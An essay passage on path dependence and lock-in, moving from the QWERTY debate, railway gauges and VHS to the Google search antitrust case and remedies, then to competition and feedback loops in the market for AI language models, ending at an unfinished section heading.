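Some of the costs of changing may result from the earlier choice. *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David, 1999) gives the example of the millennium bug, a fault that made many old computer programs likely to fail when the year 2000 arrived. Repairing them was usually more sensible than starting again, so at that point there was no mistake left to remedy. But the paper gives an expected repair bill of about $300 billion, and David argues that economists should count some of that as a cost of the earlier decisions.

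David also complains that Liebowitz and Margolis took the test of remediability from the economist Oliver Williamson but dropped his distinction between remedies that private parties can arrange and those that need a government. History can also matter without causing waste. Which company wins a contest between standards matters a great deal to its owners and workers, even if buyers would have done equally well with either standard.

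Another economist, Deirdre McCloskey, asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not yet found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard, if one existed. David replies that the question is circular, because it assumes markets correct their mistakes, which is the point in dispute. There is no general guarantee in economic theory that a market with strong network effects will settle on the best option, so David puts the burden of proof on those who say it did.

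David is right that path dependence can be worth studying even when nobody can offer a profitable remedy. But he said in his 1985 article that the market had chosen the wrong keyboard, and his most striking evidence, the claim that retraining typists paid for itself in ten days, proved unreliable. Puffert concludes that history left typists with a somewhat less efficient keyboard, but that Liebowitz and Margolis are right that switching would cost more than it is worth.

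### Wagons, gauges and video recorders

Britain's coal wagons are a stronger example of waste than the keyboard. Until the middle of the twentieth century, British railways carried coal in small, outdated wagons, many of which belonged to the collieries. Puffert reports the economic historian Peter Scott's estimate that modern wagons under railway control would have cut operating costs by about 56%. The railways kept the old wagons because the savings would have come only once most of the old wagons had been replaced, and because regulation required the railways either to carry the collieries' wagons or to pay compensation. Replacement came soon after the government nationalised the railways and the coal industry.

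This looks like third-degree path dependence, but it's impossible to be sure because Scott didn't estimate what changing the law earlier would have cost. Scott found that few coal users benefited from the small wagons, which another researcher, Van Vleck, defended as a cheap way to make small deliveries.

A locked-in standard can give way when the gains from leaving become large enough, as happened with railway gauges. By the 1870s six gauges were in wide use in North America. The cost of moving goods between them rose with long-distance traffic, and the railway companies cooperated to adopt a single standard. Britain's Great Western Railway kept its own gauge for over half a century before giving it up in 1892. Spain has not converted its railways because of the estimated cost of $5 billion. Wherever railways have settled on a single gauge, it has been one of the earliest, so conversion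 only moved lines from one old standard to another.

The real contest between VHS and Betamax is a poor example of an unbeatable early lead, because the early leader lost. Sony introduced Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Its small cassettes at first recorded only one hour, while VHS cassettes recorded two. When the American company RCA began selling VHS machines in 1977, it advertised four hours, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax.

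Liebowitz and Margolis dispute the still-common belief that Betamax had the better picture. They argue that the two formats were technically almost the same apart from tape threading and cassette size, and that the larger VHS cassette held more tape, so it could run the tape faster and give a better picture for any given playing time. Positive feedback still mattered. Puffert cites work by Cusumano and colleagues showing that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so, and that video rental shops later reinforced its lead. The rental market developed too late to explain VHS's initial lead.

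### Laboratory markets

In a laboratory, experimenters know which product is better because they set the payoffs. In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) had participants choose between two competing platforms, one of which was better by design. In some markets, only the inferior platform was available for the first third of the time. All 60 markets ended up with a single platform, and it was never the inferior one.

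In Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), the economist Tyler Cowen took this as evidence that David's theory was probably finished. Bozzo (2009) objected that the experiment did not really have increasing returns in David's sense, so there was no reason to expect participants to get stuck. The experiment also left out a large part of David's explanation, since nobody in the laboratory had spent months learning the worse platform.

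The result was fragile even in experiments. *Ongoing quest for QWERTY* (2012) reproduced it, then raised the payoffs that participants received when they failed to settle on the same platform. This did not change which platform was better, which was safer, or how much a participant could be sure of earning, but the markets no longer reliably tipped to the better platform. Other experiments with Hossain and Morgan's software found that giving the inferior platform an initial monopoly reduced efficiency.

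The follow-up, *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011), supported the original finding for platforms that differ mainly in quality. In those cases, markets tipped to the more efficient platform, even where theory allowed both to survive. Together, the experiments show that people often escape a bad start when moving is easy, but that small changes in the payoffs can stop them.

*Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, by Ballard and Boosey, models two players who look for compatible platforms and pay each time they switch. Both stay where they are as long as they are optimistic enough that their platforms already match. Otherwise they switch with some probability, which rises as they become more pessimistic and falls as switching becomes more expensive. This is closer to the typist's position, although an office choosing a typewriter faced thousands of typists rather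 than one partner.

### From typewriters to phones

The move to computers tested whether typists would leave QWERTY, since computer keyboards have no typebars and software can assign any letter to any key. In the 1980s the Apple IIc had a switch that changed its keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak's layout. David doubted at the time that many people would use it, and in 1996 Liebowitz and Margolis reported that few computer users had adopted Dvorak.

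Computers also removed much of the coordination problem. A typist in 1900 who preferred another layout had to find an employer with a matching machine. Someone with a personal computer can change the layout in the settings, and the main obstacle left is the practice needed to learn it. People still didn't switch, which could mean that the alternatives offer too little or that even a private change of habit is too much trouble. Their behavior alone doesn't show which, but the old mechanical reason for QWERTY can't explain it, because that reason had disappeared long before.

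People mostly type with their thumbs on a touchscreen, so a layout for ten fingers is not obviously the best, but English-language phones still come with QWERTY. Manufacturers install the layout buyers already know, and new buyers then learn it from their phones.

Dvorak suggested that the typewriter companies had conspired to suppress his keyboard because faster typing would mean that offices needed fewer machines. That would have made QWERTY a defended outcome, but David rejected the idea, and the manufacturers had reason enough to keep QWERTY because their customers had already learned it. Nobody owns the layout, so nobody has had a reason to track people who leave it or to pay phone makers to keep it, as Google has paid to remain the default search engine.

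## Google search: a feedback loop with an owner who pays to keep it

Changing search engines is far easier than changing keyboard layouts. The alternatives are free and take no practice, and nobody has to persuade friends to switch. Even so, Google's share of searches in the United States rose from 80% in 2009 to nearly 90% in 2020. Microsoft's Bing, in second place, had about 6%. On mobile devices, Google's share reached almost 95%.

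These figures come from an antitrust case that the US Justice Department and eleven states began in October 2020. A larger group of states soon joined with their own suit. After a nine-week trial in 2023, Judge Amit Mehta gave his findings in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024). American law allows a monopoly that results from a better product, good judgement or historical accident, but forbids a monopolist to keep its position by shutting rivals out. Mehta therefore examined the feedback that favours a large search engine separately from what Google did to protect its lead.

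### How searches lead to more searches

Each search leaves a record of what someone typed, which results they clicked and how quickly they came back to try another. Google uses these records to improve its results, and better results attract more users. More users attract advertisers, and the same records help Google pick advertisements that people will click. Google pays some of the extra revenue to phone and browser makers to make it the default, the search engine a device uses unless its owner picks another. Many people never change the default, so the payments bring in more searches, which give Google more records.

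Clicks are valuable because they show what people meant. When thousands of people misspell a name and then retype it correctly, Google can learn the correction. When people skip the first result and settle on the third, the third probably belongs higher. Navboost, one of Google's most important ranking systems, records which pages people clicked after each query.

A new telephone subscriber helps other subscribers directly, but a Google search helps other users only because Google collects the clicks, stores them and trains its systems on them. DuckDuckGo, a rival that promises more privacy, deliberately gives up part of this benefit by not linking one search to the next.

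The court found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, a 90% share, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices, a 95% share. Navboost trains on 13 months of Google's data, an amount Bing would need more than 17 years to collect.

The gap is widest for unusual queries. Any search engine gets plenty of queries about the weather, but it may never get a question that only a few people ask. Whinston, an economist who testified for the government, examined 3.7 million different phrases typed into Google or Bing. Of these, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. On mobile devices, 98.4% appeared only on Google.

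Size also helps a search engine cover its costs. In 2020 Google spent $8.4 billion running its search engine and $11.1 billion running its search advertising business. Bing's revenue from search advertising that year was $7.7 billion, less than Google spent on its search engine alone.

For a small search engine, the loop works in reverse. With few users, it collects little data, improves slowly and can't afford to buy defaults. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) calls this a negative feedback loop, though strictly it is positive feedback, because each shortfall causes another. Neeva, a search engine founded by a former Google executive, had good engineers and enough money, and it could answer about 60% of queries from its own index. But it could not become even an optional search provider on the major browsers, and it closed within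 four years of its launch.

### Where extra data stops helping

In Arthur's model, a ceiling on improvement limits how strong lock-in can become, so it matters whether more data still improve Google's results. Mehta accepted that returns diminish. A Google executive testified that each additional piece of data is worth less than the one before, though it still adds a little. But Mehta found that the point where returns start to diminish was "far from established", and he did not try to locate it.

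His evidence that additional data was still useful to Google was indirect. Storing and processing the data costs a lot, and Google keeps doing it. That shows only that the last month of data is worth more to Google than it costs to keep, not how much worse a search engine would be with a tenth as much data.

Oard, an expert witness, testified that a search engine with very little data improves faster and faster as it gets more, until the gains begin to slow. If so, a modest amount of data could help a small rival far more than sharing it would hurt Google, which is a strong argument for making Google share.

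Newer ranking systems need less user data. Google's older systems used up to a trillion examples of user behaviour, while some newer ones use about a billion, and Google built several of its large language models without any. The court concluded that these newer systems supplemented the older ones rather than replacing them. That conclusion rests on testimony from 2023, and language models have improved a great deal since, so it is the part of the opinion most likely to be out of date.

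Bing's record on desktop computers also suggests that data are only part of the explanation. Microsoft invested about $100 billion in search over two decades, and the court found that Bing's desktop results had become about as good as Google's, despite far fewer queries. Yet most desktop users still search with Google, so something other than the quality of the results must help to keep them there.

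### Whether people choose Google or just keep it

Google (2026) argues in its appeal brief that people use it because it is the best search engine. The court agreed that it was the best overall. Google's strongest example is the Firefox browser, whose maker, Mozilla, replaced Google with Yahoo as the default in 2014. Many users went back to Google by changing the setting or visiting its website. Yahoo then had fewer searches to earn money from, so it showed more advertisements, which made its results even worse. Mozilla restored Google as the default in 2017, and when it later tried other defaults, a substantial number of users again switched back to Google within days.

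Windows computers come with Microsoft's Edge browser, which uses Bing, but Google handles 80% of searches on Windows. Many people download Google's Chrome browser, although Google's share was already about 80% when Chrome appeared.

In both examples, people returned to Google after somebody else had chosen a different default for them. Google didn't have to win them back individually, and to that extent its position is self-maintaining.

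Much of the evidence on the other side comes from Google's own research. In a 2015 study, researchers secretly changed the search engine on participants' iPhones from Google to Bing, and 12 of the 26 didn't notice. Those who noticed were interested in switching back but in no great hurry. In another Google study, in 2020, more than half of the American iPhone users were unsure which search engine their browser used.

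The court also relied on Bing's share of searches made in Edge, which is about 80%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because people who dislike Bing can leave Edge for Chrome, so those who remain probably don't mind it.

Considering phones and computers separately resolves much of the disagreement. In 2016 Google estimated that if it lost the default in Safari, Apple's browser, it would win back 70% of the lost searches on Macs but only 30% on iPhones. In 2020 it projected that losing the default would reduce its iPhone searches by 60% to 80%. These are forecasts, but Google made them for its own planning and had no reason to exaggerate the power of defaults.

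People are also quicker to abandon a default when they know and prefer a rival, so a default is more likely to keep users on Google than to keep the same users on Yahoo. The Firefox episode shows how people react when a lesser-known search engine replaces a familiar one, but not what they would prefer if a good rival had been their default for the previous ten years.

Neither the court nor Google can cleanly separate quality from defaults, because defaults bring in the data that improve quality. Google says Microsoft is weak in mobile search because it was slow to see that search was moving to phones, and the court agreed that Microsoft had been slow. But once Google held the defaults on nearly every phone, Microsoft had no good way to collect the mobile searches it needed to catch up.

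### What the contracts add

Most of the loop would work the same way even if Google ignored its rivals, because people would still click on results and advertisers would still go where the users are. The payments for defaults are different because Google chose to make them, chose the terms of the contracts and renewed them.

According to the Justice Department's account of the court's findings, Apple could at first use Google's search engine and offer others alongside it. In 2005 Google, worried that Yahoo might replace it, began paying Apple a share of its advertising revenue to be the exclusive default. In 2009 and 2012 Apple asked to be allowed to make other search engines the default and still receive a share. Google refused to pay without exclusivity. The current agreement dates from 2016, and the companies renewed it in 2021.

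Google made similar arrangements for phones that run Android, its mobile operating system. Phone makers needed Google's Play Store, where Android users get their apps. To license it, they had to put a Google search box on the home screen and preinstall Chrome. Separate revenue-sharing agreements barred Samsung, Motorola and the main American carriers from preinstalling rival search services.

Together, the contracts covered the places where people entered about half of all searches in the United States. Apple devices accounted for 28% of searches, Android phones for 19.4% and other browsers for 2.3%. Another 20% went through Chrome that people had downloaded themselves, which also uses Google by default.

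In 2021, Google paid its partners $26.3 billion, nearly four times all its other search costs combined and about 18% of its $146 billion in advertising revenue.

A made-up example shows why rivals found it hard to outbid Google. Suppose Google earns $100 from a batch of Safari searches and pays Apple $35. If Apple switched to Bing, half the searches might move back to Google by other routes, and Bing might earn half as much as Google on each remaining search. Even if Bing gave Apple all $25 it earned, Apple would be $10 worse off. According to Google, Microsoft offered Apple all of its advertising revenue. Eddy Cue, the Apple executive in charge of the negotiations, testified that there was "no price" at which switching would make sense.

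Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 even though Bing was far behind. One explanation is that Apple could have become a competitor itself. It had estimated that running its own search engine would cost about $6 billion a year on top of its existing spending, and the court found that Google's payments helped persuade Apple not to try.

These contracts fit the definition of a defended outcome. Google acted when it saw a threat, first from Yahoo and later from Apple's requests for more freedom. Its response was aimed at rivals. It paid heavily for exclusivity, which kept competing search engines out of the same spot. If it had only wanted Apple's traffic, it could have paid for each search Apple sent and let Apple send other searches elsewhere.

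Google defended its position mostly by paying its partners not to leave. The one large departure on record, Firefox's switch to Yahoo, ended mainly because users and Mozilla preferred Google.

Google denies that it demanded exclusivity. It argues that Apple and Mozilla designed browsers with a single default and that it made the best offer for that position. Apple could also sell bookmarks in Safari to Bing and Yahoo, and users could change the default. An Apple executive testified that having one default was a deliberate design choice. This testimony explains why Safari has a single default, but not why Google refused to share revenue when Apple asked for more flexibility.

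The closest precedent is the government's case against Microsoft, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 2001. People bought Windows because most programs ran on it, and developers wrote programs for Windows because most people had it. That loop could sustain itself, but Netscape's Navigator browser threatened to become a platform for programs that ran on any operating system. Microsoft made agreements that kept Navigator off the easiest routes to users, such as new computers. In 2024 the district court in the Google case compared these agreements, which kept Navigator's use too low to threaten Windows, with Google's, which kept its rivals' queries too low to threaten Google. But Navigator wasn't an operating system, while most of the companies that Google kept out were rival search engines. Google faced its closest equivalent to Navigator later, when chatbots arrived.

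### Generative AI as the disturbance

No witness at the 2023 trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at Mehta's 2025 remedies hearings did. By that September, when Mehta issued the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), tens of millions of people were asking chatbots for information they would previously have searched for. Mehta thought generative AI might prove a "game changer", but found that chatbots were not yet close to replacing search engines. No existing rival had taken market share from Google, and no new search engine had entered the market.

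A chatbot can weaken the loop at two points. It is trained mostly on text, so a new company can answer many questions without years of clicks. People also open it as an app or a website, which bypasses the default in the browser's search bar. But chatbots often look up web pages before answering, which requires a search index, the stored copy of the web from which a search engine draws its results. An AI company without its own index therefore has to build one or get results from someone else.

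Google also responded in ways that didn't involve contracts. It released its first chatbot, Bard, one day before Microsoft announced a chatbot for Bing, and the 2024 opinion cites this as perhaps the clearest case of competition improving search. A company can defend its position by making a better product, which is lawful and usually good for customers, so "defended" describes how an outcome lasts and doesn't imply wrongdoing.

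The plaintiffs wanted remedies that would last up to ten years, while Google proposed three. Mehta chose six, and ruled as follows on the main proposals:

| Proposal | Decision | Terms or reason |
|---|---|---|
| End exclusive contracts | Ordered | Covers Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini chatbot app; payments cannot depend on a placement lasting more than a year |
| Share data | Ordered in part | Rivals that qualify get some of Google's index data and data on users' behaviour, but no advertising data |
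| Syndicate results | Ordered | Google must supply search results and text advertisements to rivals that qualify |
| Sell Chrome | Refused | Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restrictions |
| Ban payments for defaults | Refused | The loss of income could badly hurt phone and browser makers, and consumers too |
| Show users a choice of search engines | Refused | No good evidence that this increases competition |

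To qualify, a rival must meet security and privacy standards and have a plan to compete. AI companies can qualify too. Syndication lets a rival show Google's results while it builds its own search engine. According to the Justice Department, syndication lasts five years, and a rival may use it for no more than 40% of its queries in the first year and a smaller share after that. Rivals get the index data as a single snapshot.

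Data sharing weakens the feedback between search engines much as an adapter does in Arthur's model. But a snapshot of the web goes out of date, and syndication is designed to shrink, so much of the help is temporary. Like a temporary subsidy, the help will change the outcome only if it gets a rival to the point where it can keep going on its own. The trial evidence doesn't show where that point is for a search engine.

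Mehta refused to ban payments, which leaves the most expensive part of Google's defence in place. Google may still pay Apple to be the default in Safari, as long as Apple can change the default each year and choose different search engines for, say, private browsing. Mehta acknowledged that partners would have an incentive to stay with Google because it could pay more. He hoped that well-funded AI companies would now bid against it, and said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

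The new rules could eventually show whether Google finds another way to protect its position without exclusive contracts. A large increase in its payments after exclusivity ended, or a new kind of inducement to phone makers, would suggest that it has found one. Payments under one-year contracts would not be good evidence by themselves, because Google was already paying for defaults.

Whether chatbots have reduced Google's share of search is harder to establish. In their 2026 appeal briefs, both sides still cite its 2020 share of about 90%. Even a current figure could mislead, because the plaintiffs did not count chatbots in the search market. If people took a tenth of their questions from every search engine to ChatGPT, Google would lose a tenth of its searches but its market share would stay the same. The number of searches, and what advertisers pay for them, would be better measures of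 the effect of chatbots.

### The appeals

Mehta entered the final judgment on 5 December 2025. Google filed notice of its appeal on 16 January 2026 and asked for the ruling to be paused during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). The federal government and the states also appealed. They accept the decision not to make Google sell Chrome, but want the court to reconsider whether to ban payments.

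Google mainly argues that it won by offering a better product. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," the company told the appeals court, as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). It also objects that Mehta never found that rivals would have done better without the contracts. It says that forcing it to hand over data rewards competitors for copying it, and that AI companies are thriving without such help.

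The Justice Department replies that the law doesn't require proof of what would have happened without the contracts. They need only have contributed significantly to keeping the monopoly, as Mehta found they did, though he did not think they were the only reason it lasted.

Feedback makes it especially hard to tell how much the contracts mattered, because users' habits, Google's better data and the contracts all pushed the market the same way, just as gravity and the magnet both pull on Bedau's pendulum. Google paid billions to defend its share, even if it might have kept most of it without the contracts. That possibility matters a great deal in deciding what remedy is fair.

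The Justice Department argues that Mehta should have decided whether competition could recover without a ban on default payments before considering the harm such a ban would do to Google's partners. The states warn that without a ban, Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). But a ban would deprive companies such as Mozilla of money they use to build browsers that compete with Chrome.

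In the trial court, Google and the enforcers disagree about how to carry out the existing order. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's complaint that the enforcers want measures that go beyond the order.

The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument when the government filed its brief on 21 October 2026. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides have asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, so the judges had yet to hear the case in early December.

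## The market for AI models: strong feedback, little lock-in so far

The chatbots that now compete with Google for people's questions run on large language models. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and sell access to them. Some customers pay for a chatbot. Others connect their own software to a model through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns the model's answer, and pay by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. The market for these models has at least five sources of positive feedback, yet the lead has changed hands repeatedly.

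### Five loops

Training a model costs the same however many people use it afterwards. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites estimates of $79 million for the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1. A company that spends $100 million on training has to recover $100 per million tokens if it sells a trillion tokens, but only $1 if it sells a hundred trillion.

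The second loop runs through revenue. AI companies spend revenue from customers on chips, which they use to train better models that attract more customers. The third runs through data. When people correct a chatbot, rephrase their questions or give up, the company can train its next model on that record, much as Google learns from clicks.

In the fourth loop, other companies build tools around one supplier's models, and each tool makes that supplier more useful and harder to leave. In the fifth, AI companies use their own models to write code and run experiments, which speeds up work on the next models. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, argues that as AI takes over more of software development, control over the means of producing software becomes strategically important and new path dependencies emerge.

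AI models mostly lack direct network effects, a familiar source of positive feedback. A messaging app is useless if nobody else has it, but a model answers a person's question equally well whether or not their friends use it.

### How a small lead could compound

The fifth loop has led some people to expect that a company with a small lead could pull away until no rival could catch it. A simple model shows what that would take. Let one unit of progress be what a laboratory achieves in a month without help from AI, and suppose each unit already achieved speeds up its research by 5% of that original pace. A laboratory with n units behind it then progresses at a monthly rate of

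1 + 0.05n.

Suppose two identical laboratories start three months apart. The first is 3.2 units ahead when the second starts, 10.7 units ahead two years later, and about 36 units ahead two years after that.

However, the second laboratory still reaches every level exactly three months after the first. This is true no matter how strong the feedback is, as long as each laboratory's speed depends only on its own progress. Compounding widens the gap in capability while the delay stays at three months. To shut rivals out, the leader would have to use its advantage to take something they need, such as customers, chips or researchers, or do something within those three months that they could not undo. Three months might be enough time for this if the feedback is very strong.

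The argument also requires the leader's discoveries to stay secret, because the lead grows only if feedback widens the gap faster than copying narrows it. Suppose feedback widens the gap by 5% a month, while the follower closes 10% of it a month by reading papers, hiring the leader's staff and studying its products. The gap then halves about every 14 months.

Computing power must not be the bottleneck either. Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests on large models use many chips. If half the time on a project goes to waiting for experiments, AI that did everything else instantly would only double the pace. Researchers also compete with customers for chips, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

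Scarce chips also limit how much of the market a leader can take. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones, and within days it had to pause new subscriptions because it could not meet demand. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, by contrast, the leader can always supply the next buyer.

Finally, rivals must be unable to copy the model itself. A company can train its own model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026, according to Taboga, Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of extracting about 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies' responsibility is still disputed, and Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train Kimi K3.

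Copying answers may not be enough for long tasks. Suppose a copy has a 1% chance at each step of departing from what the original would have done. Over T steps, the chance of at least one departure is

1 − 0.99ᵀ,

which is about 10% for ten steps and 87% for two hundred. The original has practised recovering from its own mistakes, while the copy has mostly seen runs that went well. Taboga considers it an open question how far this protects the leaders.

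The leading companies also look for copying and respond to it. They hide much of the step-by-step reasoning that would be most useful to a copier, slow down accounts that seem to be harvesting answers, and disrupt the networks behind those accounts. This active defence protects their technical lead, but a company can keep that lead and still lose customers.

### Leaders that do not last

The best evidence on who uses which model comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combined OpenRouter's records with data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had each topped a combined index of benchmark tests for roughly a year, but from about April 2024 the top position changed hands much more often.

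Market shares changed quickly too. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's traffic peaked at half in early 2025. Google's passed 40% around midyear, and after August xAI took share from both with a fast, cheap coding model. In December the ten most popular models handled about 60% of all tokens, and none of them had existed in February.

Customers switched between models more readily than between companies. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and traffic to other companies' models barely changed. MIT FutureTech's workshop summary, *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, similarly reports that demand for a new model rarely comes from rival companies' users.

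This could be loyalty, habit or a well-founded preference. An earlier study, *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was heavily used at $3 per million input tokens, although Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 73% on a coding benchmark, against Claude's 60%. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the benchmark missed, that its brand mattered, or that coding tools worked better with it. Only the last is clearly a switching cost.

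Prices also point to competition. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2026) reports that the price of the cheapest model able to match GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. Companies seldom cut the price of an existing closed model, meaning one that customers can use only on the terms its maker sets. They usually release a better model at about the old price, or a cheaper model that does what the old one did.

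Much of the pressure on prices comes from open-weight models. Their makers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough chips can run the models and sell access. By late 2025, 14 open models each had at least ten sellers on OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open models cost about 87% to 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores.

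Even so, open models remained a minority choice in 2025. Their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Either the benchmarks missed something customers valued, or customers distrusted open models because of privacy, support or reputation. Most buyers pay several times more than they apparently need to, so the market could well be locked in.

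Taboga estimates that the share of OpenRouter's tokens handled by the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in one week of January 2026 to 23% in one week of July. In June, Tunguz, a venture investor, put open models at 69% of the tokens from models that could be classed as open or closed.

Open models' share of tokens can be much larger than their share of spending. If their tokens cost a tenth as much as closed models' tokens, 69% of tokens would account for only 18% of spending. OpenRouter's customers are also disproportionately young companies and app developers, and the marketplace is designed to make switching easy. Its data are good evidence of what buyers do when they can easily leave, but much weaker evidence about a bank or a hospital.

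Estimates for the wider market also show the leader losing share. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) calculates that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. The index adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal companies score 2,500. The 2023 American merger guidelines class any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, though Du calls this one moderately concentrated. The four largest companies still had 81% of the market.

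Individual uses are even more concentrated. On OpenRouter, the index was between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, and close to 8,000 for translation. A few companies dominate each kind of work at any one time, but they don't keep that position for long.

### Old customers stay while new ones choose again

Surveys of large companies show big shifts in AI suppliers' market shares but little switching between suppliers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) reports figures from Menlo Ventures, a venture firm that has invested in Anthropic. Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% to 40%, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. But only 11% of the teams Menlo surveyed had changed supplier in the past year, and 66% had moved to a newer model from a supplier they already had.

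Both can be true because the market was growing so fast. Suppose a supplier has half of a $100 million market. If the market triples while the supplier's sales grow by 60%, its share falls to 27%, even if no customer leaves. The same thing happened on OpenRouter, where weekly traffic rose from 7.5 trillion tokens in January 2026 to 58 trillion in July. Even if all the January traffic had stayed where it was, it would have been only 13% of July's. The four big American companies' closed models lost most of their share while their token traffic nearly tripled.

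So the falling shares mostly show that new business is open to competition, as one would expect if earlier sales do little to sway later buyers. They are weaker evidence of whether existing customers could leave. Some can, such as the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. But the strength of lock-in among older customers will be easier to judge once growth slows and suppliers have to win business from each other.

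Many companies have at least prepared for a move by multi-homing, or using several suppliers at once. Costa cites a January 2026 survey by Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, of 100 executives at very large companies. In it, 81% were testing or using three or more families of models, up from 68% a year earlier. OpenAI's models were in production at 78% of the companies and Anthropic's at 44%. Each investor's survey is favorable to the company that investor backs, though one measures spending and the other measures how many companies have the models in production.

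Costa thinks multi-homing will last because models are good at different things. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, started with only OpenAI's models. It then found in its own tests that Google's Gemini was strongest at drafting and an OpenAI model was strongest at pre-trial analysis. It now sends tasks to models from three companies.

Data on what firms do are less clear. On Azure, the share of firms that used only one model in a month fell from over 75% in mid-2023 to just over half in mid-2025, but most firms with several models still sent more than 90% of their tokens to one of them. Demirer and colleagues interpret this pattern as experimentation. Azure offered few widely used models from companies other than OpenAI at the time, so the figures are weak evidence of how loyal firms are to a supplier. A second supplier can be useful even when a firm hardly uses it, because the firm has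 already done the security review and signed the contract and can move work there quickly.

Individual users also spread their use across several assistants. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed people recruited mainly from technology forums in late 2025. Of 170 active users, 82% had used at least two AI assistants in the previous six months and 53% had used three or more. These were enthusiasts, about 80% of whom used AI chat daily or almost daily, so people in general probably use fewer assistants.

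The same survey found a strong advantage for the assistant people tried first. Those who began with ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while those who came to it from another assistant rated it 2.82. Starting with ChatGPT may have shaped what people expect from an assistant. People who started elsewhere may also have had different needs, or had already found something they liked better.

### The gap between open and closed models

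If a lead in AI compounds, the best closed models should be getting harder to match. Researchers usually express the gap as the time between a closed model reaching a given score and an open model reaching it.

On one widely used index, open models were nearly ten months behind the closed frontier when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. According to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the gap had shrunk to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. The latest estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026, and Ergo, an open model from Amazon, 177 days behind.

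Other tests show longer delays. Epoch AI, whose index combines many benchmarks, found that open-weight models were an average of four months behind the frontier in the first part of 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on Epoch's index for that field, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate of four to seven months from the British government's AI testing institute.

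So followers have not fallen further behind in time, and on some measures they have narrowed the gap. This is evidence against a lead that locks rivals out, but the gap in ability can grow even if the delay stays constant. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report that makes the case for open models, compares the length of task that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Closed models were doubling that length every five and a half months, and open models were 4.4 months behind, so closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same delay would mean closed models could handle tasks 4.6 times as long.

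These comparisons also cover only models that companies have released. A company that kept its best model for its own research could build a lead that no public index would show.

Open models are also losing some of their price advantage at the top. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a common index and cost 60% as much. Running a full set of tests cost only 29% less on Kimi K3 than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Kimi used so many tokens to answer. The AI newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "a state of perpetual catch-up", because closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Open models then do the older tasks cheaply. On this account, buyers still have a reason to pay for the newest closed model, but its maker has to keep producing new models.

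The leaders do respond to challengers. A few days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which went to the top of the index. Some commentators think American companies hold finished models in reserve for such moments. If they do, releasing one in response is a defence in the sense used here. But these companies release new models so often that some releases will follow a rival's launch by chance. To distinguish the two, one would have to compare how often they release models after a rival's advance and at other times.

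### A shared plug for tools

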